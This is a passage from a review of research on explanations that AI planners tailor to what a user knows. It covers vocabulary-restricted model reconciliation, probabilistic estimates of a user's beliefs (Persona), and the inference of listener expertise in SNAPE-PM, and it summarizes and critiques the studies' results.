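Projection can't do this. If HELM deletes the battery fluent, it also deletes the requirement, and the foil works again. HELM can refute the foil only by telling the user about the battery threshold, whereas forgetting leaves a shortcut in terms the user already knows. The shortcut is less informative, though, because a user who has heard only that sampling requires a reset wouldn't know that working solar panels could serve the same purpose.

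The full method works as follows:

1. Use an existing program to find an explanation by model reconciliation.
2. Try forgetting different combinations of terms, leaving out the user's vocabulary and any terms in the conclusion itself.
3. Stop when the explanation has no more statements than a set limit.
4. If no combination is short enough, go on to the next explanation.

The limit prevents the method from forgetting so much that the explanation becomes "this is true because it is true". But it also allows a "personalized" explanation to contain words the user doesn't know. The vocabulary protects familiar terms from removal, and the method removes unfamiliar terms only when the explanation is too long. If the limit in the rover example is three statements, the original explanation already meets it, so the mention of the battery stays.

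Vasileiou and Yeoh ran the method on three problems in each of four planning tasks. They created simulated users by removing parts of the system's knowledge, then varied how much the users knew, how large their vocabulary was and how short the explanation had to be. Each explanation showed why a plan was optimal. The table gives the results for a Blocksworld problem whose original explanation had 54 statements.

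| What varied | Settings | Statements in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit, as a share of the original | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 32, 38, 43, 49 |
| Minimum vocabulary, as a share of the system's terms | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 43, 43, 43, 43 |

The explanations were about as long as the limit allowed. Across all 12 problems, changing the size of the vocabulary altered their length by at most three statements. These results show that forgetting can meet a length limit, but they provide little evidence about fitting explanations to users. The extra step takes little time. Total times ranged from under a second to about three minutes, mostly because of the program that finds the original explanations, and they barely changed with the vocabulary.

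### Testing explanations in a known vocabulary

The user study in the same article gives more direct evidence. Vasileiou and Yeoh recruited 120 people through Prolific and asked them to imagine supervising a robot on a small grid. The robot went to the location they chose but also sent some data to their station, and they received an explanation of why. The researchers had replaced some terms in the explanation with Greek letters and told participants the meaning of one, two or three of them. In each of these three conditions, 20 people read an explanation that used only the vocabulary they knew, and 20 read the standard explanation.

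Participants then rated seven statements on a scale up to 5. Each cell below gives the average rating for the personalized explanation, then for the standard one.

| Statement | One known term | Two known terms | Three known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helped me understand the decision. | 3.90 / 2.65 | 4.45 / 2.60 | 3.60 / 2.70 |
| I am satisfied with it. | 3.90 / 2.70 | 4.40 / 2.65 | 3.65 / 2.90 |
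| It has sufficient detail. | 3.75 / 2.60 | 3.90 / 2.90 | 3.65 / 2.80 |
| It is complete. | 3.75 / 2.60 | 3.95 / 2.80 | 3.15 / 2.80 |
| It is useful. | 3.70 / 2.40 | 4.10 / 2.65 | 3.50 / 2.80 |
| I am confident that I understand it. | 4.15 / 2.30 | 4.30 / 2.65 | 3.45 / 2.75 |
| I could explain the behaviour to someone else. | 3.95 / 2.10 | 4.05 / 2.30 | 3.35 / 2.75 |

The personalized explanation scored higher in all 21 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The four differences that were not significant were all among people who knew three terms. Averaged over the seven statements, the advantage was 1.4 points for people who knew one term, 1.5 for those who knew two and 0.7 for those who knew three. Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest that personalization may matter less as vocabulary grows. This is plausible because a reader who knows more of the terms finds fewer gaps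 in the standard text, but the advantage did not decline steadily.

People even thought the personalized explanations did better at giving sufficient detail, although forgetting removes detail. Readers evidently don't count a statement full of unknown symbols as detail. This fits the experiment in which people preferred "a highly flammable material" to "ethyl chloride" as the cause of a fire.

However, the comparison made it easy for personalization to win. A random Greek letter gives no clue to its meaning, but someone who has never heard of motor recalibration can still guess roughly what it involves. The researchers also asked people how well they understood the explanation but didn't test their understanding. They knew exactly which terms each person understood because they had taught them those terms. A rover would have to ask, and its users might leave out words they know or claim to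 know words they only half understand.

A vocabulary would settle the choice between the samples and the motor if "recalibration" were on the user's list and the user understood the term. It wouldn't help the engineer who miscounted her battery charge, since she already knows the terms she needs. It also wouldn't help the engineer who knows about the remote command, because the method assumes the system's knowledge is correct. Vasileiou and Yeoh hope to extend the method to a dialogue in which users can ask for more or less detail, or argue against the explanation.

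### Keeping probabilities over what the user knows

Instead of deciding that a user's model is either possible or impossible, a system can give each model a probability and revise it during the conversation. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, do this for dialogues in which a person and a program exchange arguments. The program starts by treating all the models as equally likely. When someone puts forward an argument *A*, the program obtains the probability *p* that the user gives to it and updates each model *m*:

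- if *A* holds in *m*, the new probability is *p* × P(*m*) / P(*A*);
- if it doesn't, the new probability is (1 − *p*) × P(*m*) / (1 − P(*A*)).

Here P(*m*) is the model's previous probability, and P(*A*) is the total previous probability of all the models in which the argument *A* holds. The updated probabilities of those models therefore add up to *p*, and those of the other models add up to 1 − *p*.

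HELM's inference is the extreme case where *p* is 1. A user who raises the naive foil seems to believe that sampling has no battery requirement, so HELM discards the 16 models that include one. If the user were only 90% sure, those models would keep a combined probability of 10%.

Probabilities could also let the rover infer more from the same foil, because users who know one fact tend to know related ones. Suppose 40% of users know about both the battery threshold and the solar panels, 40% know about neither, and 10% know about each one alone. Half of all users then know about the panels, but only 20% of those who don't know about the threshold do. The naive foil therefore lowers the chance that the user knows about the panels from 50% to 20%. If the rover started with all models equally likely, as Tang and colleagues do, the chance would stay at 50%.

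The method, called Persona, also adjusts for differences in how people express confidence. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. For each person, Persona estimates the rating they would give an even chance and how strongly they distort probabilities. In a worked example, it converts a rating of 0.6 into a probability of about 0.67.

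To test this, Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed the data from 184. Each person debated with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue was suitable for a company event. In every round, they rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments, and ranked four possible views of the venue. The researchers then checked how well Persona could predict the ranking in the next round from the earlier ones.

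Persona predicted significantly better than two older methods in all four rounds tested. In rounds two to four, but not in round five, its adjustment for each person also did significantly better than using the same adjustment for everyone or none at all. Three of those six significant results had p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, in tests that looked only for differences in Persona's favour. In a separate test of how strongly people believed particular arguments, Persona did no better than the version with no adjustment. The evidence for updating probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence for adjusting them to each person.

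The study tested only the estimates. Tang and colleagues leave using them to choose better arguments, and applying the method to planning, to later work. Estimating a person's model would also be harder for a rover. The study's participants chose among four views and ranked all of them in every round, which gave the program direct information about their models. Nobody could rank the 32 models in the rover's lattice, let alone the 4,096 in a full lattice over 12 predicates. The method also assumes that the person and the program share a vocabulary.

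### Inferring expertise from how people respond

A system can avoid these extra questions by tracking the listener's reactions. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a program that explains the board game Quarto while estimating the listener's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to cooperate. The program separately tracks how well the listener has understood each piece of information. After each response, it updates its estimates and chooses what to explain next.

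The estimate of expertise draws on an earlier study with people, in which listeners who considered themselves more expert gave more positive signals, such as "yes" or "okay". Negative signals did not correlate with expertise. The program estimates mental load from features of the listener's speech, including the number and variety of words.

This kind of evidence could separate the operator from the engineer even when they raise the same foil. HELM uses only the user's objections and ignores signs of agreement, which were the informative signals in the Quarto study. But those signs correlated with people's own ratings of their expertise, and a polite beginner may also say "yes" often. Robrecht and colleagues tested the new program with five simulated listeners and found that it developed a different strategy for each. This shows that the program responds to differences in feedback, but not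 that its estimates are right for real people or that they understand the game better as a result.

Language models can easily reword an explanation for a particular audience, but they need information about who that audience is. Robrecht and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which students rated a language model's explanations of computer code as useful. They also cite a 2024 discussion of GPT-4's ability to adapt to specific groups of users, which didn't make clear how the system would determine a user's group. As of July 2025, they saw a lack of research on how language models select a type of explanation for a particular user.
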